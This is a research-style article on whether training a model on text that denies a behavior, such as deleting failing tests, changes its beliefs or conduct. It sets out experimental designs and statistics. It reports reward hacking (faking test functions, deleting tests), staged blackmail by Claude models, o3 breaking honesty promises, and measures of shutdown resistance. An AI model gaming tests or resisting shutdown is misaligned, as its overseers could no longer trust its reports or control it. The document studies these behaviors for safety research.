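# Telling What a Language Model Knows from What It Does after Training on Text That Denies a Behavior

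## What a model can learn from a sentence that denies a behavior

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, from which it picks up facts, styles and habits of conduct. Many of these documents concern AI systems, and some deny that a system behaves in a certain way. For example, a company may write that its assistant does not lie to users, or a researcher may write that a certain model never cheated on an exam. It is far from obvious what a model learns from such a denial. Its answers may come to match either the denial or what the writer denied, and its conduct may shift in either direction or stay the same.

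Our example is the sentence "The assistant never deletes failing tests." Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should. When a test fails, the honest response is to repair the code. An AI assistant with access to the files could instead delete the test, and the test report would then show no failures even though the code is still broken.

Deleting the test is a case of reward hacking. During part of their training, models receive a numerical score, the reward, for what they do. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way the scoring works instead of doing the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues set up a simple case where a model solves small Python problems and can see the grading code, which calls a function named "test". The model can pass without solving anything by writing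 its own "test" function that always returns "True". Milder cases count too, such as a phone review that hides the phone's faults because the request asked for a positive impression. OpenAI gives an example of the closely related habit of reward-seeking. A user asked a model for a random odd number, stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

Most experiments on denied behavior use reward hacking, partly because a program can often detect it. Either the function changed or it did not.

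### How training turns text into a model

Training software first splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. Suppose the text so far is "The assistant never deletes failing" and the model assigns the next token, "tests", a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the probability had been 0.25, the loss would have been about 1.39. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce these probabilities, very slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

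The adjustment does not depend on whether the sentence is true. It makes "tests" more probable after the words before it, and it would do something very similar if the sentence lacked the word "never". A model learns how "never" changes the claim only to the extent that this helps it predict other text, such as a following sentence in which the writer praises the assistant for repairing the code.

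Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is by far the largest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes pretraining as learning to predict what comes next given the opening of a document, such as a book. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one model family. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then came a short stage on long documents.

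Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this had up to three parts. Supervised finetuning continues the same next-token prediction on example conversations. Preference tuning shifts the model toward the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward hacking arises in this part. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and midtraining together took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

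"Finetuning" is a general word for continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. "Midtraining" is used even more loosely. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the last 50 billion tokens of a 550-billion-token run, which had longer documents and better data, and mentions a debate over whether midtraining is a separate stage. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for training on a batch of documents about how the model should behave before any training on example conversations.

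The order of training can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a small model on different documents. In one set, the writers attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and in the other, to a liking for American things. The researchers then finetuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Because of the documents, the first copy then favored cheaper items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

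### Synthetic document finetuning

Researchers can't easily change one claim throughout the internet text a model learns from. To study how a particular claim affects a model, they instead use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model further on articles, papers and posts that all assume the claim is true. Another language model writes these documents.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a full procedure for teaching a model a new claim. They start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model proposes types of document (news stories, textbook chapters, academic papers) and ideas for each type, then writes the full texts, criticizes them and revises them. The researchers start each document with a fixed tag, which they exclude from the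 loss so that the model being trained doesn't learn to produce it. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing assistant model on the mixture as if this were more pretraining. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the new claim in unrelated conversations.

For the running example, a researcher might generate a trade-magazine article on why teams trust the assistant with their test files, a paper that counts deletions and finds none, and a forum thread in which a programmer recalls a rival product that did delete tests. The claim these documents assume, that the assistant does not delete tests, is itself a denial. Writers can also deny a behavior by surrounding text that asserts it with notices that the text is false, or by describing the opposite behavior. In any of these forms, a long document about not deleting tests tends to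 explain what deleting them would involve and why anyone would be tempted to do it.

A researcher can teach a model a fact by training it on documents that state the fact or on conversations in which the assistant states it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Teaching Claude Why* and found that documents teach knowledge better. They believe this is because a model has already learned a great deal of true information from documents, whereas a run of conversations asserting something new might teach it that the assistant makes things up. Anthropic has used the document technique in training its production models since Claude Opus 4.5.

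### Four things the sentence could teach

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of documents built around the sentence "The assistant never deletes failing tests." It could have learned that the denial is true. It would then answer no when asked whether the assistant deletes failing tests, and it would give low probability to statements that the assistant does.

The model could instead have learned the opposite claim, that the assistant deletes failing tests. The words "assistant", "deletes" and "tests" occur together in many documents, and training may strengthen that association more than it strengthens the effect of "never".

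A model could also learn about the behavior itself. Deleting a test may have been an unlikely move for it before training, but now it has the idea that assistants might do this and knows how. This knowledge leaves open whether the assistant really does it. Finally, the documents could raise or lower the model's propensity, meaning how often it deletes a test when a situation allows it and nobody has told it to.

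"Know" and "believe" are shorthand here for what a model's answers and probabilities show. The four outcomes need not occur together, and all the combinations below are possible in principle.

| What the model took from the documents | "Does the assistant delete tests?" | With a failing test in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| The denial, and a lower propensity | No | Repairs the code |
| The denial, the method, and a higher propensity | No | Deletes the test more often than before |
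| The affirmed claim, propensity unchanged | Yes | Acts as it did before |
| The affirmed claim, and a higher propensity | Yes | Deletes the test more often than before |
| The topic and the method only | As it would have answered before | Acts as before, but can explain the trick if asked |

If a tester only asks the question, the models in the top two rows both answer "No," even though one of them is the model to worry about.

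Researchers have measured such splits. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to criticize a text containing that law, it correctly identified the law as false. Its apparent belief therefore depended on how they asked. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about a fictional setting in which Claude aims to fulfill the user's intent and "will NEVER reward hack". These documents both flatly denied the behavior and described the opposite conduct. In the largest model of their main series, reward hacking fell, but the share of responses in which the model reasoned about how to maximize its reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. The researchers attribute the rise to a claim in some documents that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward, which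 drew the model's attention to reward while arguing against the hack.

A sentence about "the assistant" bears on a model's own behavior only if the model treats itself as that assistant. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate this with a film star who has lost his memory and reads in a newspaper that a star with his name needs a daily medicine. He doesn't take it, because he doesn't know the article is about him. Something similar happens in trained models. After training on documents about Claude's intended character, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

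### Acting on a statement that is absent from the prompt

When a user types "never delete failing tests" into a conversation, the instruction is in the text the model is processing. The task is harder when the model has only seen a sentence saying that the assistant never deletes failing tests in training documents from weeks or months earlier. Now the model sees just some code and a failing test, and it has to connect them to that sentence by itself for the sentence to affect what it does. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning does not appear in the text before the model. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately, without writing "1989", must have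 combined two separately learned facts internally.

Berglund and colleagues ran an early test of whether this extends to conduct. They invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then addressed an English question to Pangolin and checked whether the model replied in German. When the training set repeated each description word for word 300 times, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model, a difference they attributed to noise. When they used 300 different rephrasings of each description, the rate rose to 17%. This effect of varied wording is why SDF pipelines are designed to produce diverse documents, and why the running example has to stand for thousands of differently worded texts.

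In their experiments, even the smallest models learned to recall what Pangolin does, given enough data, but they were much worse than the larger ones at doing it. A model could likewise recite that the assistant never deletes failing tests without being any less likely to delete them.

Statements in training text can also have a real but small effect on behavior. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a chat model on conversations in which the assistant always refused medical questions, together with plain statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts. The statements consistently made the model more likely to answer questions about those body parts, but by an amount a user would hardly notice. The log-odds of answering rose by 0.58, averaged over 20 runs. Meinke and Evans describe this as comparable to going from a 1% to a 3% chance of answering, but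 an increase of 0.58 would raise 1% only to about 2%.

An effect can also stay out of sight until later training brings it out. In another experiment Berglund and colleagues took two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One had trained on the Pangolin descriptions. The other had trained on the same data with Pangolin removed. Both then went through reinforcement learning on writing film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

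R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where y is the review, sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and is_german is 1 for a German text and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and contained no hint about German. The version without the descriptions learned to write cheerful English reviews and leveled off at a reward of 0.94. The version with them was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. Knowing what Pangolin does had shown the model where to look for reward, and the training did the rest.

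However, all the Pangolin descriptions were affirmative. The experiment shows that a description can supply the idea for a reward hack, but it did not test documents that read "Pangolin never answers in German". A model might well have found the German reward from that sentence too.

### Why developers care

Writing that condemns AI misbehavior ends up in the training data of later models. Tice and colleagues note that this data already includes text ranging from fiction about hostile machines to technical safety papers on reward hacking. Their filter for AI-related text flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, although it was broad and also flagged text about fictional non-human villains. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then asked both to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in invented scenarios. On the main set of questions, the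 unfiltered model chose misbehavior 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Because the filter removed warnings and condemnations along with the stories, we can't tell from this gap which kind of text was responsible.

Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged tests. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think the models most likely learned from science fiction to expect such behavior from AIs. For most of their experiments, they used models pretrained before Anthropic published its study of the blackmail tests, so that none could have trained on a description of the scenario.

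## How the training texts are matched and compared

Researchers have more control over what a model reads about a behavior if they write the training documents themselves instead of filtering existing text, as Tice and colleagues did. They can train one copy of a model on documents that affirm a claim and another on documents that deny it, then compare the two. The comparison isolates the effect of the denial only if the documents are otherwise alike, but denying a claim usually changes much else in a document.

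### Three forms of negated text

Negated text is training text that denies a claim. The affirmed claim is the positive statement that the text denies, which in the running example is "The assistant deletes failing tests." A writer can deny this claim in three ways.

A clause denial puts the negation inside the sentence that states the claim: "The assistant does not delete failing tests."

False-label text asserts a claim and surrounds it with notices that the claim is false. For example, an article might describe how the assistant deleted failing tests, with a line above and below the story warning that it is untrue. The *research note on negated reward hacking*, an informal report of a few days' work, used a language model to add such warnings to the start and end of existing documents about reward hacks.

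A contrary portrayal describes the opposite behavior, such as "When a test fails, the assistant finds the fault in the code and repairs it." It may or may not mention deletion. Documents can also mix the forms, as Hu and colleagues' documents did.

Results from one form do not carry over to another, because each form gives the model a different prediction problem. If a false-label article has 900 words plus a 40-word notice at each end, about 92% of its words are the same as those in the affirmative article. Training makes those words more probable much as it would without the notices. The model could in principle use the opening notice to predict the article differently, but training does little to encourage this because the next word is the same whether the story is true or false.

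In a clause denial, "not" comes right before the words it reverses, so the model can learn to predict "delete failing tests" after "the assistant does not" without learning to predict it after "the assistant" alone. A contrary portrayal that leaves out deletion can't strengthen the link between assistants and deletion. It also describes honest conduct, which a clause denial need not do. If cheating falls after training on such a portrayal, the description of honest repair may be the cause, and the result doesn't show how the model handles "not".

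### Five arms

An arm is one group in an experiment. Here each arm is a copy of the same starting model with its own training. Five arms are enough to separate the effects that matter:

- the untouched model, which gets no document training;
- an off-topic model, which trains on documents that have nothing to do with the behavior, such as articles on bridge maintenance;
- a topic-only model, which trains on documents that discuss deleting tests but take no side on whether the assistant does it, such as a tutorial on finding deleted tests in a project's history;
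- an affirmative model, which trains on documents saying that the assistant deletes failing tests;
- a negated model, which trains on documents denying it, in one stated form.

The off-topic arm controls for changes that document training causes whatever the documents say. Hu and colleagues noticed that their document-trained models wrote correct Python functions less often than models without that training. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents about the motives of people who use AI assistants, and reported lower scores on some benchmarks and more answers in the wrong format. A model that document training has made worse at repairing code might delete more tests for that reason alone.

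This correction can be large. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. Their control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated general text. Both models then saw example decisions that covered five of the rules. On the other two rules, the largest model they used made the right choice 53% of the time after the charter documents and 19% after the unrelated text. The charter documents can therefore account for 34 of the 53 points.

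Researchers most often leave out the topic-only arm, and some evidence suggests that it matters. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

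The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time after the first set of documents and 24% after the second, both well below its rate before any document training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty and promise-keeping more salient, whichever side each authority took. The 16-point gap between the copies doesn't show this shared drop, which the researchers could see only because they also had the untouched model. A topic-only arm would have let them test their explanation.

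Such an arm is hard to write, however. A long neutral discussion of deleting tests may still suggest that assistants do it, since there would otherwise be little reason to discuss it. The closest thing in Kumar and colleagues' study is a set of documents in which people use AI assistants simply to get the task done, and even these contain a claim about users, though a bland one.

### An example with invented rates

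Suppose a researcher gives each of the five models 1,000 coding tasks with a failing test and counts how often the model deletes the test. In this invented example, the rates are 4% for the untouched model, 5% for the off-topic model, 8% for the topic-only model, 12% for the affirmative model and 9% for the negated model.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Invented difference |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic minus untouched | Document training as such | 5 − 4 = 1 point |
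| Topic-only minus off-topic | Topic exposure | 8 − 5 = 3 points |
| Affirmative minus topic-only | The affirmed claim | 12 − 8 = 4 points |
| Negated minus topic-only | The denial | 9 − 8 = 1 point |
| Affirmative minus negated | Polarity, meaning whether the text affirms or denies | 12 − 9 = 3 points |

The rate of test deletion rises from 4% in the untouched model to 9% in the negated model. The other arms show that 1 of those 5 percentage points comes from document training, 3 come from the topic and 1 comes from the denial. A researcher with only the untouched and negated models might conclude that the denial had more than doubled the rate. A researcher with only the affirmative and negated models would correctly see that the negated model's rate is 3 points lower, but would miss that it is still more than twice the untouched model's.

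The right comparison depends on the question. Someone studying how models learn negation would compare the negated model with the topic-only one. A developer deciding whether to train on such documents needs the total effect, because the documents introduce the topic along with the denial. If the denial lowered the rate by 2 points from the topic-only model's 8%, the model would still be at 6%, which is worse than before training.

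Percentage points are also a poor unit when rates are low. Højmark and colleagues point out that a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move, and they compare arms in log-odds instead. The log-odds here are the natural logarithm of the probability that the model deletes the test divided by the probability that it doesn't. An increase from 5% to 8% raises the log-odds by 0.50, compared with 0.32 for an increase from 9% to 12%. Topic exposure and polarity each had a 3-point effect in the table, but topic exposure had the larger effect in log-odds.

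### Counting answers and counting runs

The 3-point polarity gap might be luck. To check, the researcher can compute its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from observing a limited number of trials. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n trials, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With the invented rates, the standard error of the gap is √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91/1,000) = √0.0001875, or about 0.0137. The gap of 0.03 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, just past the customary threshold of about 2. The 1-point effect of the denial is only 0.8 standard errors, and the researcher would need roughly 6,200 trials per arm to bring it up to 2.

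Even then, the calculation covers only the chance variation in these particular models' answers, not the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same documents can produce noticeably different models, because the seed (the random starting condition of a run) determines things like the order in which the model sees the documents. A researcher who trained one affirmative and one negated model has only one run per arm, however many answers each model gives.

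Suppose that the deletion rates of models trained on the same documents with different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is also an invented figure. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, even when the two sets of documents have the same effect, so a gap of 3 points would be ordinary. Collecting 100,000 answers from each model would barely reduce this variation, but training eight models on each set would bring the standard error of the difference between the two averages down to 3 × √(2/8) = 1.5 points.

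Real runs can vary by more than that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one finetune that differed only in the seed. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. This 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. Other results hardly moved, and all three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, every time. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread separately for each outcome.

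Misalignment scores can be just as unstable. The *research note on negated reward hacking* averages several tests of misaligned behavior into one score, on which higher is worse. With one seed, the model trained on affirmative documents scored 0.062 and the model trained on false-label documents scored 0.147. With another seed, the scores were 0.142 and 0.073. Either seed alone would have supported a confident conclusion about which model was more misaligned, but the two conclusions would have been opposite.

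Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to compare conditions by run. They tested whether documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it was later trained on hackable tasks. The error bars in their main results pool the evaluation samples from all runs in a condition. In an appendix, they note that this can understate the variation between runs, and they redo the analysis with one score per run.

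Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, and five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny used a permutation test, which tries every way of dividing the nine scores into a group of four and a group of five. It then counts how many divisions give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Of the 126 possible divisions, only the actual one does, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with so few runs.

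The same arithmetic limits how low the p-value can be in other experiments. With two runs per arm, even a perfect separation gives p = 0.33, and with three it gives 0.10. When the arms are equal in size, an experiment needs at least four runs per arm to get below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the lowest possible value is then about 0.03.

Kumar and colleagues trained three models per condition, each with a different seed but all on the same corpus. Comparing the three shows how much training varies, but all three would learn from any odd phrasing in the corpus. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to generate the documents again from scratch.

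### What has to match

The affirmative and negated documents should use the key words equally often, so that both models see "delete" and "test" together about the same number of times. The two sets should contain the same number of tokens, because more text means more adjustments to the weights, and the same number of documents, because many short texts offer more variety than a few long ones. The training schedule must also be the same, including the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the number of steps and the share of ordinary web text in the mixture. Both arms should use the same list of seeds.

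Few studies do all of this. Hu and colleagues' two sets had similar keyword frequencies, but the negated set had 92.3 million tokens and the affirmative one had 149.9 million. To see whether the size difference mattered, they tested the models partway through training and found that most of the change in reward hacking came within about the first 59 million tokens. Højmark and colleagues matched the number of tokens and documents, the tone, the structure and the variety of document types. They acknowledge that a difference they did not think of could still favor one set.

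Negation makes three of these things especially hard to match. One is length, because warnings add words. Shortening the article to make room for them would make it differ from the affirmative version. It is probably better to add neutral notices of the same length to the affirmative article, such as a line about where it first appeared.

Tone could also affect the results. A notice that a story is false sounds like a warning, which might teach a model that the subject is dangerous or that the text is about misconduct. The *research note on negated reward hacking* tested this by training models on false-label documents about unrelated subjects, the singer Ed Sheeran and the rebranding of X. These models had misalignment scores of 0.043 and 0.032, compared with 0.023 for the untouched model and 0.147 for the model trained on false-label documents about reward hacking. The note concludes that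 the content, not the notices, probably caused the higher score. However, the 0.147 came from the higher-scoring of two seeds, and the other scored 0.073. Without a topic-only arm, the experiment also can't separate the effect of what the documents said about reward hacking from the effect of the topic itself.

The third is repetition of the claim. A notice that spells out what is false repeats the claim, so the model reads it more often in the negated documents than in the affirmative ones. If a contrary portrayal never mentions deletion, the two sets can't match on keywords, but if it mentions deletion as often as the affirmative documents do, it has mostly become a clause denial.

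### Matching by filling in a blank

Kumar and colleagues matched their training texts more thoroughly than the other studies described here. They wrote four sets of documents that differ in the main motive they attribute to people who use AI assistants: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done.

The researchers began with 1,675 combinations of a field, a kind of user and a task, drawn from public reports on how people use AI. A language model judged whether the same person doing the same task could plausibly have each of the four motives, and 1,625 combinations passed. The researchers then fixed a blueprint for each document with the type of text, length, names, place and date. The model used the blueprint to write an outline with one blank for the person's motive.

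Next, the model wrote the full text four times, with instructions that differed only in the description of the motive. In one group of four newspaper articles, a product manager uses an AI assistant to draft a strategy document. In one version the aim is to make the product usable by people with severe motor impairments, and in another it is to advance the manager's own career.

The researchers supplied the names because, in a trial run, the model had used the same invented person in more than half of the documents. When one text in a group of four failed a quality check, they regenerated or dropped the whole group. This left 12,358 training documents in each set, and the sets differed by at most 3.8% in total words.

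The instructions also banned negation. The model had to state what the main motive is without phrases such as "rather than" or "not for themselves", and a second pass removed any that remained. One reason Kumar and colleagues give for the ban is that models can adopt claims that documents mark as false. The ban also keeps the four versions parallel, since none needs a warning or a sentence about what people don't do.

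Other recent studies use similar wording. Baines and colleagues contrast dispatchers who follow a charter with dispatchers who maximize profit, and Højmark and colleagues contrast a grader who wants one coding style with users who want another. In each case, both sides are affirmative claims. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means that the best-matched experiments can't show what a denial does.

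Researchers could still use the blank to study denial. They might write an outline about a software team's release day, with one blank for what the assistant did about a failing test. One version would say that the assistant deleted the test, another would say that it did not delete the test, and a topic-only version would mention deletion only as something the team's guidelines cover.

Instructions to the writing model need care, though, because the model may write a prohibition into the text. Kumar and colleagues ran into this when they made extra documents to check whether gloomy or cheerful writing alone could explain their results. The documents described good and bad luck, and the researchers told the model that no person could have caused the outcome. The sentence "there was no one to blame", or a variant, then appeared in 64% of the bad-luck documents, and the researchers had to remove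 it. Many of the early good-luck stories also focused on the disaster the person had escaped. A model told to write about an assistant without mentioning deleted tests might similarly write, in thousands of texts, that nobody deleted anything.

### Why one claim is not enough

If a researcher has matched everything and the negated model correctly answers that the assistant does not delete tests, the model may have learned to take account of denials. It may instead have learned only this one fact, perhaps because of particular wording in the documents.

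In an online forum exchange, a researcher described finetuning a model on a false claim with several kinds of disclaimer. Stating that the document was false had little effect. Disclaimers of about the same length that attributed the claim to a known fiction writer, or had a credible expert call it false, lowered the model's belief considerably. A reader objected that a single claim could not show whether the model had learned to pay attention to the denial or only to disbelieve that fact. The researcher agreed and attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals seemed to make a large difference, and the effect was hard to reproduce with general denials.

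The remedy is to use several unrelated claims and change which ones the documents deny from run to run. In one run, the documents might affirm that the assistant deletes tests and deny that a certain bridge opened in 1931, and in the next they might do the reverse. If denial lowers the model's belief in both claims, the wording of one claim can't explain the effect.

Højmark and colleagues did something similar with three features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They picked features with no correct answer and trained in both directions on each, which cancels out a model's general tendency toward one style. The results were fairly consistent across the three features. Deleting tests lacks this symmetry because one side is good conduct and the other is cheating.

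Results on reward hacking may also not generalize to other behaviors. Jose and Stastny suggest that reward hacking is discussed unusually often in pretraining data and is closely tied to broader ideas of misalignment. A denial that fails in this case might work for a less familiar behavior.

The design needs 64 training runs. The topic-only, affirmative and negated arms take 60, with four runs per arm for each of five claims, and an off-topic arm shared by all the claims takes the other 4. The *research note on negated reward hacking* included untouched, affirmative and negated models and two sets of off-topic documents. It had no topic-only arm, and it tested one behavior with two seeds.

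## Measuring the probability of the denied claim and of the denied act

The deletion rates in the five-arm example came from counting how often each model deleted a test in 1,000 tasks. Counting requires many answers when the behavior is rare. To distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 1.8% by two standard errors, a researcher would need roughly 1,800 answers from each model. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a researcher who can see those probabilities can detect the same change without collecting any answers. This doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so the researcher still needs as many runs.

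### From token probabilities to log-odds

Suppose a researcher gives a model the opening "When a test fails, the assistant" and measures the probability of two continuations. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deletes it" | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.100 | −2.30 | −1.15 |
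| "repairs the faulty code" | 0.30, 0.60, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.081 | −2.51 | −0.63 |

Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole continuation. The product becomes tiny for long continuations, so researchers add the logarithms instead. The sum is the log-probability of the continuation, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

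The difference between two log-probabilities is the log-odds of one continuation against the other. Here it is −2.30 − (−2.51) = 0.21 nats in favor of "deletes it". Adding one nat to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. One nat raises 50% to 73%, but raises 1% only to 2.7%.

### The claim and the act

The table shows scores for a statement about the assistant. To measure the model's conduct, a researcher would instead have to prompt it with a coding task that has a failing test and score two continuations: the start of a command that deletes the test file and the start of an edit to the faulty code.

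The probability of the statement and the probability of the deletion command come from the same model, and it is easy to report one as if it were the other. Training on denials could lower the first and raise the second.

Some tests fall between measuring the denied claim and measuring the denied act. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures misaligned actions by asking, for example, whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown, and computing the probability that it chooses to resist. This answer is closer to the act than a statement about AI systems in general, but the model is still only saying what it would do.

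*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) scores the conduct itself by measuring the probability of replies that exhibit it. The researchers pair a misaligned reply with an aligned reply of the same length for each prompt, using prompts unrelated to the training data. They then subtract the average log-probability of the aligned replies from that of the misaligned ones. They preferred this margin to scores from a judge model because the judge used only about ten distinct scores, so a misalignment rate based on a cutoff mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. The margin can also rise because the aligned replies became less probable, which can happen for reasons unrelated to misalignment, so the researchers report the two averages separately where they can.

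Scoring the opening words of an act works best when the act starts right away. A coding agent may read files and try several repairs before deleting a test at its twentieth step. The probability of a deletion command at the first step is a poor predictor of that later deletion, so the researcher has to count deletions over many full runs instead.

### Precautions

A low probability for "deletes it" may only mean that the model would have written "removes it", so researchers compare the probabilities of two candidates in the same position. In the example, the result depends on how they score the candidates. Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens favors "deletes it" by 0.21 nats, partly because it has fewer tokens. Averaging them favors "repairs the faulty code" by 0.52 nats.

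Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, use the averages. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and measured the preference for the false capital as

r = exp(L_false) / (exp(L_true) + exp(L_false))

where L is a candidate's average log-probability per token. In the invented example, r for "deletes it" is 0.37, and the same formula with sums gives 0.55. As they point out, r is a preference between two named answers and not the probability that the model will write the false one. The safest course is to choose candidates of equal length, such as "deletes it" and "repairs it", so that the two methods agree.

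A model may also favor one answer label whatever the question is. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 when asked whether the assistant deletes failing tests, and 0.25 when asked whether the assistant does not delete them. The model leans toward "no" on both questions, so the first number alone is weak evidence that it has learned the denial. The log-odds of "yes" are −0.85 for the affirmed claim and −1.10 for the denial. Half the difference is 0.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.53 that the assistant deletes tests, so the model barely favors the claim over its denial. Tian and Rizoiu apply this correction to their true-or-false questions. When a question offers two options, researchers similarly present the options in both orders and average the results.

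Real models do lean toward answering "no". *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1. For the model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the probabilities taken from the first token of each answer was off by 0.293 on average. The model answered "no" to both statements in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in only 4.

Another reason to score the negated sentence is that models often overlook the "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that eight recent models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, and models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. Such a model could give a high probability to "The assistant does not delete failing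 tests" just because it finds "The assistant deletes failing tests" probable. If the two scores always move together, they measure the model's familiarity with the words.

Test prompts for the act should leave out the denial for a similar reason. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word and then measured its probability. In most of the models, the instruction made the word more probable at first. They studied an instruction in the prompt, not a denial in training text, but the effect could distort a test of either.

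The result also depends on wording. Tian and Rizoiu phrased each fact in five ways. In two small models trained on 500 false statements per fact, the false capital ranked above the true one in 55% of cases, but it did so on all five phrasings in only 30%.

Finally, a score needs a baseline, because a model may have favored one candidate before any training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores six fixed replies to each question by average log-probability and takes the highest as the model's choice. The researchers report how the model's choices changed from before training. To isolate the effect of a denial, they would also need the topic-only arm.

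### Meinke and Evans and the direction-adjusted effect

Meinke and Evans measured changes in conduct this way in their experiment on medical refusals with Llama-2 7B Chat. The example conversations covered 16 body parts and 16 objects. A question about an infected ear got a reply beginning with "Sorry", and one about a broken chair got a reply beginning with "Sure".

In each run, the researchers left four body parts and four objects out of the conversations. The model instead trained on plain statements about these topics, in 200 wordings, which said that assistants should answer questions about two of the body parts and two of the objects and refuse questions about the rest. If the knee was held out, for example, the conversations pointed toward refusing questions about it, while the statements might say to answer them.

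The control model, trained on the same conversations without the statements, had learned the pattern well. On topics it had not seen, it gave "Sure" a median probability of 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

The direction-adjusted effect compares the two models on one topic x:

DAE = s · ( ln[ p_M(Sure | x) / p_M(Sorry | x) ] − ln[ p_D(Sure | x) / p_D(Sorry | x) ] )

Here p_M is the probability from the model that also trained on the statements, and p_D is the probability from the control. Each logarithm is the log-odds of advising rather than refusing, judged by the first word of the reply, and the difference between them is the shift the statements caused. The factor s is +1 if the statements called for answering questions about x and −1 if they called for refusing, so a shift in the intended direction always counts as positive. For a topic with no such statements, s is 0. Meinke and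 Evans averaged the effect over the test prompts in each run, then averaged the 20 runs.

The balance between the two directions matters because, if training on any statements had made the model more likely to say "Sure", this would have added to the effect for half of the topics and subtracted from it for the other half.

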